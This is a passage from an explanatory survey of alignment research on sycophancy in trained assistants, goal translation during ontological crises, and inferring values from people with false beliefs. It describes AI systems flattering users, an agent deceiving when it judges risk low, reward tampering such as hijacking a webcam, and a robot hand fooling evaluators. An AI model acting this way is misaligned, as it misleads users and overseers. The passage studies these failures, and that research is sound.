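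However, the researchers created these beliefs by instruction. They told the overconfident agent that it put the risk below 10% and rarely updated this belief, "even after failures". They told the pessimistic agent that the risk was above 90% and also that safety was its highest priority, which changed its goal as well as its belief. They told the conflicted agent to calculate how often it had been caught and to keep its estimate between 0.10 and 0.60. The results show that models follow such instructions despite contrary evidence, but not that ordinary training produces such beliefs.

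### Does a real assistant have one dial?

Xu and colleagues assume the one-dial model and don't measure it inside any system. They also assume that the dial's two predictions must add up to 1, which puts the boundaries at 0.5. The trap depends on this trade-off, because if the predictions had to add up to 1.4 instead, one dial could match 0.6 and 0.8 exactly, and an assistant that started by agreeing would learn to be honest.

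*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) looked for a distinction that a sycophantic assistant might lack, by comparing a model's internal activity when it agreed with true claims and with false ones. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the two kinds of agreement were almost the same (a cosine similarity of about 0.99, where 1 means the same direction). By layer 25 they were almost unrelated (about 0.07), and the researchers could increase one kind with little effect on the other.

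*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) studied twelve models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, many of the same *attention heads* (components that move information between words) were active both when the model judged a false statement and when a user pressed it to agree with one. Switching off these shared heads in the small model Gemma-2-2B raised its rate of sycophantic agreement from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy at judging facts barely changed (69% to 70%). The shared heads therefore seem to help the model avoid agreeing with claims it has already detected as false.

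These results count against the idea that a sycophantic model can't tell true from false. They don't directly refute the one-dial model, because its dial represents what people approve of. An assistant might know that the earth is round and still be wrong about how users react to hearing it.

A stronger objection is that sycophancy doesn't require any mistake about approval. Designers usually train assistants to score highly with a reward model based on people's comparisons of answers. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analysed an idealised version of this process. In their version, training multiplies each answer's probability by exp(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the training. It then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. They proved that when β is small, agreement becomes more common if agreeing answers have a higher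 average reward than corrections.

In this account, the starting share of agreement affects how far behaviour shifts but not in which direction. For example, if an assistant agrees 90% of the time at first, and each agreement earns a reward of 0.6 and each correction 0.8, then with β = 20 its rate of agreement falls to 14%. The one-dial assistant with the same starting point would move towards 100%. Real training is more complicated than the formula, but it adjusts the network using the rewards themselves, and the network doesn't first have to form a belief about approval.

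Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia also measured how often reward models favour flattery. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the assistant's answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 corrective responses to each, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several responses made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), all five reward models tested favoured users' wrong answers more than 24% of the time, and two did so about 60% of the time.

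Cheng et al. (2026), published in *Science*, found that AI models giving personal advice affirmed users' actions 49% more often than human respondents did. More than 2,400 people then took part in experiments with sycophantic and non-sycophantic AI (Stanford, 2026). The sycophantic version made people surer that they were right and keener to use the AI again. An assistant with an accurate model of what such users like would flatter them.

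Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) offer a third explanation in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, arguing that models treat a user's claim as evidence and give it too much weight. They tested two versions of GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna) and two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) on questions the models could answer correctly, adding a claim in favour of a wrong option. Credible outside sources swayed the models more than users did. The users' claims had about the same effect whether the answer would go to the user or only to a private grader. Training on approval may have created this tendency, but the models didn't seem to be trying to please anyone when they answered.

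### Changing what an agent can believe

Xu and colleagues propose *subjective model engineering*, which means designing the set of beliefs an agent can hold so that none would justify an unsafe action. They contrast it with adjusting rewards, which may stop working when the agent meets a situation with different rewards.

The proposal fits the deception model better than the sycophancy model. Designers can make the deceptive agent safe by removing its optimistic beliefs, but the sycophantic assistant already has too few beliefs. The obvious repair is to have it represent approval and correctness separately, though it would still be honest only where honesty earns more approval.

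They suggest three ways to put the idea into practice. One is to build the agent from separate modules, including a risk assessor that can't output a risk below a fixed minimum. The right minimum depends on what the agent stands to gain. With the payoffs in the experiment, deception stops being worthwhile to the agent once the estimated risk exceeds 0.45, so a minimum of 0.5 prevents it. If success brought 1,000 instead of 100, that threshold would rise to 0.9, and the same agent would deceive. Designers would therefore need to know the agent's payoffs in situations they hadn't foreseen. An agent that overestimates risk may also refuse legitimate work.

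Another suggestion is to include more examples of failure, ambiguity and caution in the text that a model first learns from. Whether this would reduce sycophancy depends partly on when the habit develops. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports that an early study found sycophancy in models before any training on human preferences, but that the result did not replicate on OpenAI's base models.

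The last suggestion is to find the circuits that represent a dangerous belief and remove them. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, came close to this for sycophancy. In Llama-3.1-8B, they found a few attention heads that pass on the user's stated opinion before the model retrieves its answer. Switching these off removed most of the sycophantic agreement, with little loss of accuracy. But in two other models the opinion was spread over more heads, and when a user asked "Are you sure?", different heads were responsible. Switching off these heads also isn't the same as removing a belief about what earns approval, because the heads carry the user's opinion.

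Removing circuits can also do damage. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad deleted a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy in open models. The models became less sycophantic and kept most of their other abilities, but they also became less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources. Unmodified models differed in the same way. Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21% of the time and a credible source's suggestion 27% of the time, compared with 78% and 98% for Sonnet 5. For half of the questions in that comparison, the model's initial answer was wrong and the suggestion was correct.

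Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia propose correcting the reward instead, by subtracting a penalty whenever an answer endorses a user's false belief. They calculated the smallest change to the trained assistant that prevents it from being more sycophantic than it was before training. The penalty works only if designers know which beliefs are false and can reliably detect agreement, even when an answer only hints at it. If the detector makes systematic errors, training may teach the assistant to exploit them.

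## Translating a goal when the agent's model is replaced

Unlike the one-dial assistant, many agents can replace a faulty model, but a better model may leave them with a goal that no longer refers to anything. De Blanc called this an *ontological crisis* in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). For example, suppose an agent has learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model, which may not include atoms, that definition no longer applies to anything in the model.

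Formally, the goal is a utility function U, which assigns a number to each state of the old model, O₀. The agent compares plans by the numbers U assigns to the states they lead to. U assigns no numbers to the states of the new model, O₁, so the agent can't compare plans until it has a translated goal.

People go through similar crises. *Ontological Crisis*, a reference page on the rationality and AI forum LessWrong, gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God. Pärnpuu (2016), in the philosophy master's thesis *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, adds that such a person may keep helping the poor for a new reason. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that people can keep their values when their knowledge of physics changes radically because they don't define those values at the lowest level. Someone who learns that a chair is mostly empty space still wants to sit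 on it. An agent can't keep its goal in this way if its programmers wrote that goal in terms of atoms.

### Four squares that turn out to be five

De Blanc tested a goal-translation method on an agent in a corridor. The agent at first believes that the corridor has four squares (W, X, Y and Z), and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and if it tries to move past an end, it stays where it is. Its sensor shows only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The agent then learns that the corridor has five squares.

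| Model | Square | Moving left leads to | Moving right leads to | Sensor shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | W | W | X | Left end |
| Old | X | W | Y | Neither |
| Old | Y | X | Z | Neither |
| Old | Z | Y | Z | Right end |
| New | 1 | 1 | 2 | Left end |
| New | 2 | 1 | 3 | Neither |
| New | 3 | 2 | 4 | Neither |
| New | 4 | 3 | 5 | Neither |
| New | 5 | 4 | 5 | Right end |

The old goal gives Z a utility of 1 and the other old squares 0. To extend it, the method searches for a mapping φ from each new square to a probability distribution over the old ones. A new square's utility is then the average utility of the old squares, weighted by those probabilities. De Blanc requires φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. If the models have nearly the same structure, φ should match their states nearly one to one.

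The method also uses a mapping ψ from old squares to new ones. It judges φ and ψ by how well each model can predict the other. Take a new square, translate it with φ, use the old model to predict the result of a move, and translate the result back with ψ. The answer should match the new model's own prediction. The same should hold in the other direction, and the translated models should agree about what the sensor will show. The method chooses φ and ψ to minimise the total mismatch:

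Σₘ D(T₁ᵐ ‖ ψT₀ᵐφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₘ D(T₀ᵐ ‖ φT₁ᵐψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

Tᵐ is the matrix that shows where move m leads, A is the matrix of sensor readings, and the subscripts 0 and 1 stand for the old and new models. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over the squares. The original paper's printed formula has an extra matrix in each sensor term, but its text describes the version above. Moves and readings in the corridor are deterministic, so each divergence is ln(1/q), where q is the probability that the translated prediction gives to the correct result.

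De Blanc's program started from random values and improved them step by step. The best of ten runs gave this φ, in which each column shows how one new square translates:

| Old square | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Z | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The middle square has no clear counterpart, so φ divides it almost evenly between X and Y. Suppose the agent moves right from square 3 to square 4. φ maps square 3 to X with probability 0.503 and to Y with probability 0.496, and moving right leads from X to Y and from Y to Z. The matching ψ maps Y to square 4 with probability 0.715 and always maps Z to square 5. The translated prediction therefore gives square 4 a probability of 0.503 × 0.715 = 0.36, which adds ln(1/0.36), or about 1.02, to the mismatch. The total mismatch is about 6.9. No choice of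 φ and ψ can make it zero, because four states can't exactly reproduce the behaviour of five.

The ends are easier to translate. Square 5 produces the right-end reading, and Z is the only old square that also produces it, so translating square 5 as anything but Z would increase the mismatch. Since only Z has any utility, square 5 gets a utility of 1 and the other new squares get 0 (the bottom row of the table). The agent therefore goes to the right-hand end of the longer corridor.

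De Blanc considered one other answer barely plausible, which was to stop one step short of the end because the corridor is longer than the agent expected. The method rules this out. If φ turned square 4 into Z, the translated prediction would be a right-end reading where the sensor shows neither end. The correct reading would then have zero probability, making the mismatch infinite.

This goal was easy to translate because a distinctive sensor reading marks it. If the agent's goal had been to stand on X, square 2 would have a utility of 1 and the middle square about 0.5, although it is unclear whether the middle square should count at all. Translating the middle square into the old model and back returns the same square only 28% of the time. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it needs too much computation for large models.

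### A difference that predictions leave out

A more serious problem arises when one old state splits into two that lead to the same predictions but matter differently to people. Suppose the cleaning robot's old model has two states, *clean* and *dirty*, with utilities of 1 and 0. The robot can sweep the floor and empty the dust into the bin, sweep the floor and tip the dust over the neighbour's fence, or wait until the floor gets dirty again. In the old model, sweeping leads to *clean* wherever the robot puts the dust.

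The robot then gets a better model, which splits *clean* into *binned* and *dumped*. Its camera shows a spotless floor in both states. In either state, waiting leads to *dirty* and sweeping again changes nothing. The family cares very much which one the robot brings about.

Suppose φ turns *dumped* into *clean* with probability p and into *dirty* otherwise. The camera shows no dirt, and the translated prediction gives that reading a probability of p, so the sensor term is ln(1/p), which is zero only if p = 1. Lowering p never reduces the terms for the robot's actions. When the old model predicts the new one, p makes no difference, because in the old model each action leads to the same state from *clean* as from *dirty*. When the new model predicts the old one, raising p never increases the terms, because the correct result of any sweeping is *clean*. For example, tipping the dust over the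 fence from *dirty* leads to *dumped*, which translates to *clean* with probability p, adding another ln(1/p). The best φ therefore turns *dumped* into *clean*, and the same reasoning applies to *binned*. Both states get a utility of 1, so the translated goal gives the robot no reason to prefer the bin to the neighbour's garden.

More computation wouldn't help, because swapping the names of the two new states, and of the two ways of sweeping, would leave the model unchanged. A mapping based only on structure therefore gives no reason to favour *binned*. Several translated goals fit the old one equally well, including one under which both states are valuable and one under which only *binned* is. The family could choose between them, but their preference isn't part of either model's predictions.

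Human concepts may often split like this. *Reward splintering for AI design* treats happiness as a bundle of correlated features and examines what happens to a reward based on it when those features stop occurring together. As long as people who smile are generally also satisfied with their lives, a goal can refer to "happy people" without specifying which feature matters. If an agent finds a way to produce one feature without the other, the old goal doesn't specify which to pursue.

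### When a translation must exist

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves conditions under which an agent can be certain that one of its concepts has a counterpart in another agent's model. The paper considers two agents, Alice and Bob, who give the same probabilities to two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. Each agent's latent variable accounts for everything that connects the observations, so X₁ and X₂ are independent once its value is known.

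Under these assumptions, Alice can guarantee that Bob's latent variable determines hers only if she could work hers out from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. Temperature is an example of such a variable. In a gas at equilibrium, measuring either of two separate portions reveals the temperature of both, and once the temperature is known, the detailed state of one portion provides no further information about the other.

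In the proof, Bob may use any latent variable that explains the connection between X₁ and X₂, including X₁ or X₂ itself. The guarantee therefore holds for every choice Bob could make only if Alice's variable is a function of X₁ and also a function of X₂. Conversely, if either observation alone determines Alice's variable, then the two observations share that information. Bob's latent variable accounts for everything they share, so it must contain Alice's variable.

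The result also holds approximately. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes which side came up more often in the first batch. The second batch almost always gives the same answer, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. The theorem implies that the coin's bias determines the answer to within about 0.12 bits.

The distinction between *binned* and *dumped* doesn't meet the condition, because later images of the floor contain no trace of where the dust went. The robot's old model is a counterexample, since it predicts the images just as well without the distinction. A goal stated in terms of something like temperature is much safer. The old and new models need to agree only about the two observations. But Wentworth and Lorell prove only that a translation exists, and the agents still have to find out which of their variables correspond. Many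 pairs of observations also have no such latent variable.

### Carbon atoms and the diamond maximiser

The best-known thought experiment about ontological crises uses a goal that seems much easier to define than cleanliness. In Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, a page on a reference site that covers AI safety, programmers want an agent with unlimited computing power to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. They define the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms.

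The programmers may not know what carbon atoms ultimately consist of, and they may not know how the agent's model represents carbon. The second problem is likely to come up first, because an agent will probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovers new physics.

The thought experiment isolates the first difficulty by giving the agent a model that its programmers can read. They know about atoms but not about nuclei, so they let the agent consider only universes of classical atoms. Every carbon atom appears in the model as an object of type 6, with a list of the atoms bonded to it. The agent favours the universes that best explain its observations. For each possible action, it counts the type-6 objects bonded to exactly four others, averages the count over the likely universes, and chooses the action with the highest average. Arbital calls this agent AIXI-atomic,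 after AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable explanation of its inputs.

Experiments then reveal nuclear and quantum effects. A person who wanted diamonds would probably decide that a carbon atom is an atom with six protons in its nucleus, and keep pursuing the same goal. AIXI-atomic can't do this, because protons don't exist in any universe it can consider. The simplest explanation left to it is a universe of classical atoms containing an enormous computer, which simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the agent's camera. AIXI-atomic would try to increase the amount of diamond outside this imagined simulation. Its resulting behaviour is unclear, but it would no longer be trying to make real diamonds.

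Letting the agent believe in quantum universes wouldn't fix this. If its goal still counted only type-6 objects, every quantum universe would score zero whatever the agent did. Its decisions would depend only on the few improbable universes where it could still affect the count. An agent that thinks quantum universes are impossible therefore behaves just like one that believes in them but gives them all the same utility.

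Arbital calls translating a goal into a new model *utility rebinding* and offers no formula for it. Physics alone can't provide one, because rebinding requires deciding what matters. Carbon-14 forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. Whether it counts as carbon depends on what the programmers care about, and they can't have considered the question before they knew about neutrons. Similarly, once people who care about "persons" think of minds as having parts, they have to decide how much they care about chimpanzees, which have only some of those parts.

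The page suggests some ways to start. Designers could restrict the agent to models that represent objects and causes explicitly. A program could then search each new model for whatever has the structure of diamond, or for whatever causes pictures labelled "diamond", and the agent could ask its programmers about unclear cases. But the agent also needs a concept of "programmer". If its definition of a programmer refers to carbon atoms as basic objects, discovering that they are not basic may leave it unable to identify its programmers when it needs their help.

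### Easier and harder changes

Pärnpuu argues that ontological crises are not a single problem and that researchers should start with the easier kinds.

| Kind of change | Example | What the translation needs |
|---|---|---|
| Simple reduction | Heat turns out to be the motion of molecules | A "bridge law" that links the old category to the new one |
| Multiple realisability | Different patterns of brain activity turn out to produce the same pain | More evidence, and sometimes a theory of what the patterns have in common |
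| Incommensurability | Einstein's concept of mass replaces Newton's | An understanding of both theories |
| Environmental context | A program that handled only letters meets punctuation | A decision about whether the new features matter to the goal |
| Social context | A society extends the concept of a person | Evidence from how people speak and behave |

The first three kinds, ordered from easiest to hardest, involve a change in the level of detail. In the last two, the environment or the society changes instead. Pärnpuu adapts the corridor in one example of a changed environment. The agent still moves only left and right, but it now sees itself in a grid of four rows. If all the rows have four squares, it can reach the right-hand edge as before. If the top row has a fifth square and the agent is in the second row, it can't reach the square furthest to the right, and its old goal doesn't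 specify whether the end of its own row is good enough.

The categories are helpful, but they don't settle how to translate a goal. Replacing "carbon" with "six protons" uses a simple bridge law, yet the carbon-14 question remains. The difficulty is clearer with multiple realisability, where one old category corresponds to several new ones. An agent with the goal of relieving pain should treat different patterns of brain activity as the same thing, but the cleaning robot should treat *binned* and *dumped* as different, because the right translation depends on what people care about.

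Sometimes no translation is appropriate. Pärnpuu imagines people in the Middle Ages who believe witches cause disease and build a machine to prevent disease by killing witches. If the machine learns about bacteria, it should return to the reason for its goal, preventing disease, rather than look for whatever most resembles a witch in its new model. But its programmers may never have given it that reason.

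A bad translation may also be hard to notice. Pärnpuu reproduces Stuart Armstrong's ranking of how dangerous different outcomes would be. Armstrong thought an agent would pose little danger if the crisis scrambled its goal so badly that its actions could no longer affect the result. He rated a goal that resembles the old one with a lot of noise added as the most dangerous, because people would struggle to detect the change. The ranking is speculative, but it fits the distinction between misaligned behaviour and incompetence, since an agent with a slightly wrong goal can still act competently.

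### Agents that never change their ontology

An ontological crisis can happen only if an agent abandons the model that defines its goal. An agent whose beliefs and goal share one fixed ontology never does this. If new observations don't fit, it either becomes more and more confused or finds a way to explain them in its original terms, and its goal still applies in both cases. AIXI-atomic is such an agent, so strictly speaking it never has an ontological crisis.

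This is a fair correction to the account of how such agents fail, but it doesn't make them safe. AIXI-atomic's goal is well defined but no longer has anything to do with the diamonds its programmers wanted. Unlike the one-dial assistant, whose predictions stayed wrong, AIXI-atomic can learn to predict everything its camera will show and still pursue the wrong outcome.

De Blanc also considers an agent that starts out with many possible ontologies. The programmers would write a utility function for one of them, and a program would translate it into all the others before anyone switched the agent on. The agent would avoid an ontological crisis while running, but the translations would still have to be right.

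A commenter on Arbital's page objects that nobody would write a real agent's goal by hand in this way. If the agent had learned from experience what "programmer" means, it could learn the meaning again under its new physics, or the meaning would adjust along with its other beliefs. This could well work for the corridor and the change from atoms to nuclei. It helps less with the neighbour's fence, because an agent that has learned "clean" from pictures of clean floors can study the pictures again with its new model, but they will fit *dumped* as well as *binned*.

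### Goals about observations

An agent doesn't need to translate a goal that refers only to its own observations, because the possible sensor readings stay the same when the model changes. For example, an agent whose goal is to see the reading from the right end of a corridor can keep that goal whether its model has four squares or five. AIXI has this type of goal, since it tries to maximise the numbers it receives through a reward channel.

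De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because programmers care about what happens in the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for that. An agent may be able to increase its reward by tampering with the signal. For example, if the programmers rewarded AIXI for seeing pictures of diamonds, it might build a machine that takes over its webcam and shows it such pictures.

How much this matters depends on what the agent can do. The agent in the corridor has only two moves and can't reach its own sensor to tamper with it. But preventing tampering wouldn't help the family with the cleaning robot, because an untouched camera shows the same clean floor wherever the dust went. A second camera facing the neighbour's garden would show whether the dust went there, but someone would have to think of installing it.

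### Networks without a separate goal

The most basic objection is that these examples don't resemble today's agents. De Blanc's method needs a list of states and a utility for each one. In a language model, one network both represents the world and chooses actions, and training adjusts both functions together, so engineers can't simply take out the goal, translate it and put it back.

It isn't clear what a network's ontology would be. One could split its calculation F into two steps, F(x) = R(O(x)), where O turns the input x into a description of the world and R uses that description to choose an output. But the split could come after any of the network's many layers, and each choice gives a different O. If describing and choosing are mixed together throughout the network, it may be that none of these is really an ontology.

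The experiments in earlier sections partly support the objection. The actor and critic of the CoinRun agent favoured different things, and the mouse in the maze had several goals. But one of the Manhattan networks had a map and a separate "goal compass", and researchers could steer the taxi by editing either the compass or the taxi's position on the map. So a network can have a recognisable world model and something like a separate goal without anyone designing it that way.

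Agents that plan with a learned encoder can also face the translation problem in practice. The robot in the first section compared its plans with a target z_g, the encoder's representation of a photograph of a spotless floor. If engineers retrain the encoder, the same numbers may represent something else, and the robot could competently pursue the wrong outcome. The engineers can fix this by encoding the photograph again with the new encoder, which requires no mapping between the old and new models. The new target will still omit anything the photograph doesn't show, such as the neighbour's garden.

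Pärnpuu accepts that a neural network might keep its goal through changes of model without containing any category that people could locate, and thinks its internal design would hardly matter if it did so reliably. But that reliability would be difficult to confirm, so Pärnpuu prefers designs in which an outside observer can find the categories. The observer could then check that "diamond" still means diamond after each change, whereas watching the agent's behaviour might reveal a mistake only after the agent had acted on it.

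## Misreading a person who plans with a different model

De Blanc's agent had a goal that its programmers wrote down. Many agents instead have to work out what people want by watching how they act, and people act on their own world models, which may be wrong.

*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky et al., 2023) gives the example of Alice, who is walking through a city to get a coffee. She would much rather go to a small bakery than to a fast-food shop where she has to queue and overpay. But the bakery is in a courtyard that can only be reached through a building, and she doesn't know the building is unlocked, so she goes to the fast-food shop. A machine that assumes she knows the whole map will conclude that she prefers the fast-food shop. If its job is to fetch her coffee, it will go there instead of to the bakery, even though its own map of the city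 is perfect.

### From behaviour to reward

Reinforcement learning looks for a policy that does well on a given reward, while *inverse reinforcement learning* looks for the reward that would explain someone's behaviour. The advantage over copying the behaviour is that a reward carries over to new situations. A machine that sees someone avoid spinach at home, and infers that they dislike it, can predict that they will avoid it in a restaurant.

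The inference uses Bayes' rule. Let R be a possible reward function and ζ (zeta) the recorded sequence of situations and actions. Then

P(R | ζ) = P(ζ | R) P(R) / P(ζ)

P(R) is the probability the machine assigned to R beforehand, and P(ζ | R) is the probability that someone with this reward would act as the person did. To calculate P(ζ | R), the machine works out a good policy for R, usually allowing for some random mistakes, and multiplies together the probabilities that this policy gives to the observed actions. But it works out the policy using T, the true probabilities of where each action leads, so in effect it assumes that the person knows these probabilities.

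Rane and colleagues drop this assumption. They suppose that the person plans with a simplified model, T̃, which they call a *construal*, and they infer the reward and the construal together:

P(R, T̃ | ζ) = P(ζ | R, T̃) P(R, T̃) / P(ζ)

In the theory behind this work, a person includes a detail in a construal, their simplified model of the situation, only if the improvement to the plan outweighs the effort of thinking about that detail. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a driver overtaking on a motorway, who has to think about the car in front and the one in the passing lane but can ignore a car parked at the roadside.

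Suppose a machine sees Alice make three trips in different neighbourhoods. In the first, the bakery is on the street and she goes there. In the other two, the bakery is behind an unlocked building and she gets fast food. Assume she picks her favourite 95% of the time when she can see a way to both shops, and always picks fast food when she can't see a way to the bakery.

| Alice prefers | Knows about the unlocked buildings | Probability of the three trips |
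|---|---|---|
| Bakery | Yes | 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 0.002 |
| Bakery | No | 0.95 × 1 × 1 = 0.95 |
| Fast food | Yes | 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.045 |
| Fast food | No | 0.05 × 1 × 1 = 0.05 |

The standard method uses only the two rows in which Alice knows the map. If it starts with both preferences equally likely, it assigns a 95% probability to her preferring fast food. The joint method, starting with all four rows equally likely, assigns a 91% probability to her preferring the bakery. Without the trip to the street-side bakery, the other two trips would have made fast food more likely under the joint method too.

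### How much a wrong assumption could cost

To estimate the possible damage, Rane and colleagues borrow a theorem from Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*. It limits how much total reward a machine can lose by ignoring the construal:

loss ≤ γ · R_max / (1 − γ)² × d

Here γ is the discount factor, which makes a reward count for less with each step of delay, and R_max is the largest possible size of a one-step reward. The last term, d, is the largest total difference between the two models' transition probabilities for any one action in one situation, where the total is the sum of the absolute differences over all possible results. If a door always opens in one model but only 95% of the time in the other, the total is 0.05 for "opens" plus 0.05 for "stays shut", or 0.1.

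With γ = 0.9, R_max = 1 and d = 0.1, the bound is 0.9 / 0.01 × 0.1 = 9. The most reward anyone could collect is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so the theorem does not rule out losing almost all of it because of a small error about someone's beliefs.

This is an upper bound, so the actual loss can be smaller. Viano and colleagues call the bound tight, but in their example showing this, the loss is γ/(1 − γ) times d, or only 0.9 with the same numbers. In that example, the expert's action leads to a bad outcome 5% of the time, but the same action would be safe for the machine. The machine matches how often the expert ended up in each state, so it deliberately chooses the bad outcome 5% of the time.

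The bound is even less informative about Alice. She is certain that an open door is locked, so d has its maximum value of 2 and the bound is 180. Total reward here can only range from −10 to 10, so no two policies could differ by more than 20. The theorem was also meant for an expert who acts in a different environment, such as someone demonstrating how to drive in a different car. Alice walks through the same city as the machine but has a false belief about it.

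### Mazes with hidden shortcuts

Rane and colleagues' simulations are better evidence. They used three small mazes, each with a pink goal, a yellow goal and several square blocks. Most of each block was dark blue and impassable, but some blocks contained light blue "notches" that people could walk through. Some simulated walkers used the notches, while others treated every block as solid.

In the hardest case, the walker preferred pink but ignored notches. The walker could reach pink in only one of the three mazes and went to yellow in the other two. The standard method confidently inferred a preference for yellow, while the joint method correctly inferred pink. When walkers used notches, the two methods performed about equally well. Both methods used the same paths, so the standard method's false assumption about the walker's beliefs caused the error.

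The researchers then showed the paths to 100 people and asked whether each walker had realised they could walk through notches and whether they preferred pink. In the hardest case, 70% of the participants got the preference right, compared with 98% or 99% in the other three. Their average answers correlated at 0.97 with the joint method's answers and at 0.76 with the standard method's.

These correlations rest on only four cases. The instructions also told participants that some people might not notice the notches, so a goal might seem inaccessible to them. The study shows that most people can take someone's mistaken beliefs into account when prompted, but not that they do so unprompted.

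### Shared concepts and shared values

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Concept Alignment* that before machines can share people's values, they need to understand the world in terms of the same concepts that people use. They compare the problem to an adult and a young child disagreeing about how to share juice fairly. The child thinks that a tall, thin glass holds more than a short, wide one, so the two can't agree on what a fair share is.

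A shared language doesn't guarantee shared concepts. One image classifier learned to apply the label "wolf" to pictures with snow in the background. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word might mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and the speaker's behaviour would fit both.

The Alice example supports a narrower conclusion, because she and the machine both have the concept of an unlocked building and she is only missing a fact. The walkers in the mazes come closer to having different concepts from the machine, since some of them merge notches and walls into a single category. Under the joint method, the machine keeps its own accurate map and adds a model of the walker's map, so it needs to be able to represent the person's concepts but doesn't have to adopt them.

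### Telling a false belief from an unusual preference

A false belief and an unusual preference can produce much the same behaviour, so it is difficult to infer both at once. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, therefore learn the beliefs first. Their program takes records of a person doing tasks with known goals and searches for the laws of motion under which the person's actions would have been nearly ideal. It then uses those laws to interpret the person's actions when the goal is unknown. The known tasks need to have different goals, because with a single task any behaviour could be explained by a belief that every action leads straight to the goal.

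Unlike the standard method, this method recovered the right rewards in a grid world with simulated users who had false beliefs. Estimating beliefs and rewards together did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first. Rane and colleagues' joint method had an easier problem, since its walkers could overlook only notches.

Reddy and colleagues also tested their program on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players acted as if gravity were weaker than it was, and the program found that their actions fit a slower version of the game better than the real one. For each command, the program worked out where the craft would have gone in that slower game and chose the real action that came closest. With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less. On a seven-point scale,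 their average agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25. The help also cut the craft's average speed by 30%, so some of the improvement may have come from slower flight.

Some false beliefs are harder to detect than others. Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers who tended to overlook different things, and tried to infer each driver's tendencies from 125 trips. They could identify a tendency to ignore traffic cones more accurately than a tendency to ignore parked cars. The penalty was 10 points for hitting a cone and 100 for hitting a parked car. The simulated drivers pay attention to whatever matters most for the plan, and this usually outweighs a tendency to ignore parked cars, so that tendency has little effect on their driving. If real drivers are similar, their most dangerous blind spots may leave the least evidence. The researchers later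 applied the method to traffic scenes recorded on real roads, but the drivers were still simulated.

### Feedback from a mistaken observer

People also teach machines by rating their behaviour, and the ratings can reflect false beliefs too. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) discusses a case in which a simulated robot hand had to grasp a ball. The evaluators watched videos and sometimes thought the hand was holding the ball when the hand was only in front of it, so their approval rewarded the wrong behaviour. If the machine knew what the evaluators believed, it could treat their approval as evidence that they value a real grasp.

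Lang and Forré represent a belief as a list of features, each with a strength, and assume that a rating is the sum of the features' values weighted by those strengths. Suppose an evaluator values a secure grasp at *a* and a gentle one at *b*. A grasp that looks secure but rough on video gets a rating of *a*, and one that looks secure and gentle gets *a* + *b*, so the machine can work out both values. If every grasp looks either both secure and gentle or neither, the machine can learn only the sum, so it can't tell how good a secure but rough grasp would be.

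Lang and Forré prove that this ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs about the videos cover, in a mathematical sense, all the combinations of features that can occur. The machine's features can differ from the evaluator's, as long as a linear formula can translate them into the evaluator's features in a way that fits the evaluator's beliefs. They suggest using a large pre-trained model to supply such features, but haven't tested this.

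### Do language models use what they know about beliefs?

A language model could recognise that Alice doesn't know about the unlocked building and still predict that she will walk through it. The benchmark *SimpleToM* (2024) tests for this by asking what a character in a short story knows, what the character will do next, and whether that behaviour is reasonable. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) ran it on three models in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*. Llama-3.1-8B was right about the character's state of mind 99.4% of the time but about the behaviour only 28.9% of the time. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would have scored 50%. The model must have made a systematic mistake, perhaps by predicting what someone who knew all the facts would do.

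Reminding the model of the character's state of mind raised its score for behaviour to 63.2%, and brief extra training on a related question raised it further, to 69.7%. The model therefore had much of the ability it needed but didn't use it by default. Worked examples raised the score to 66.0% but lowered the model's score for judging the behaviour from 26.2% to 14.0%. All three models were small, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest current systems.

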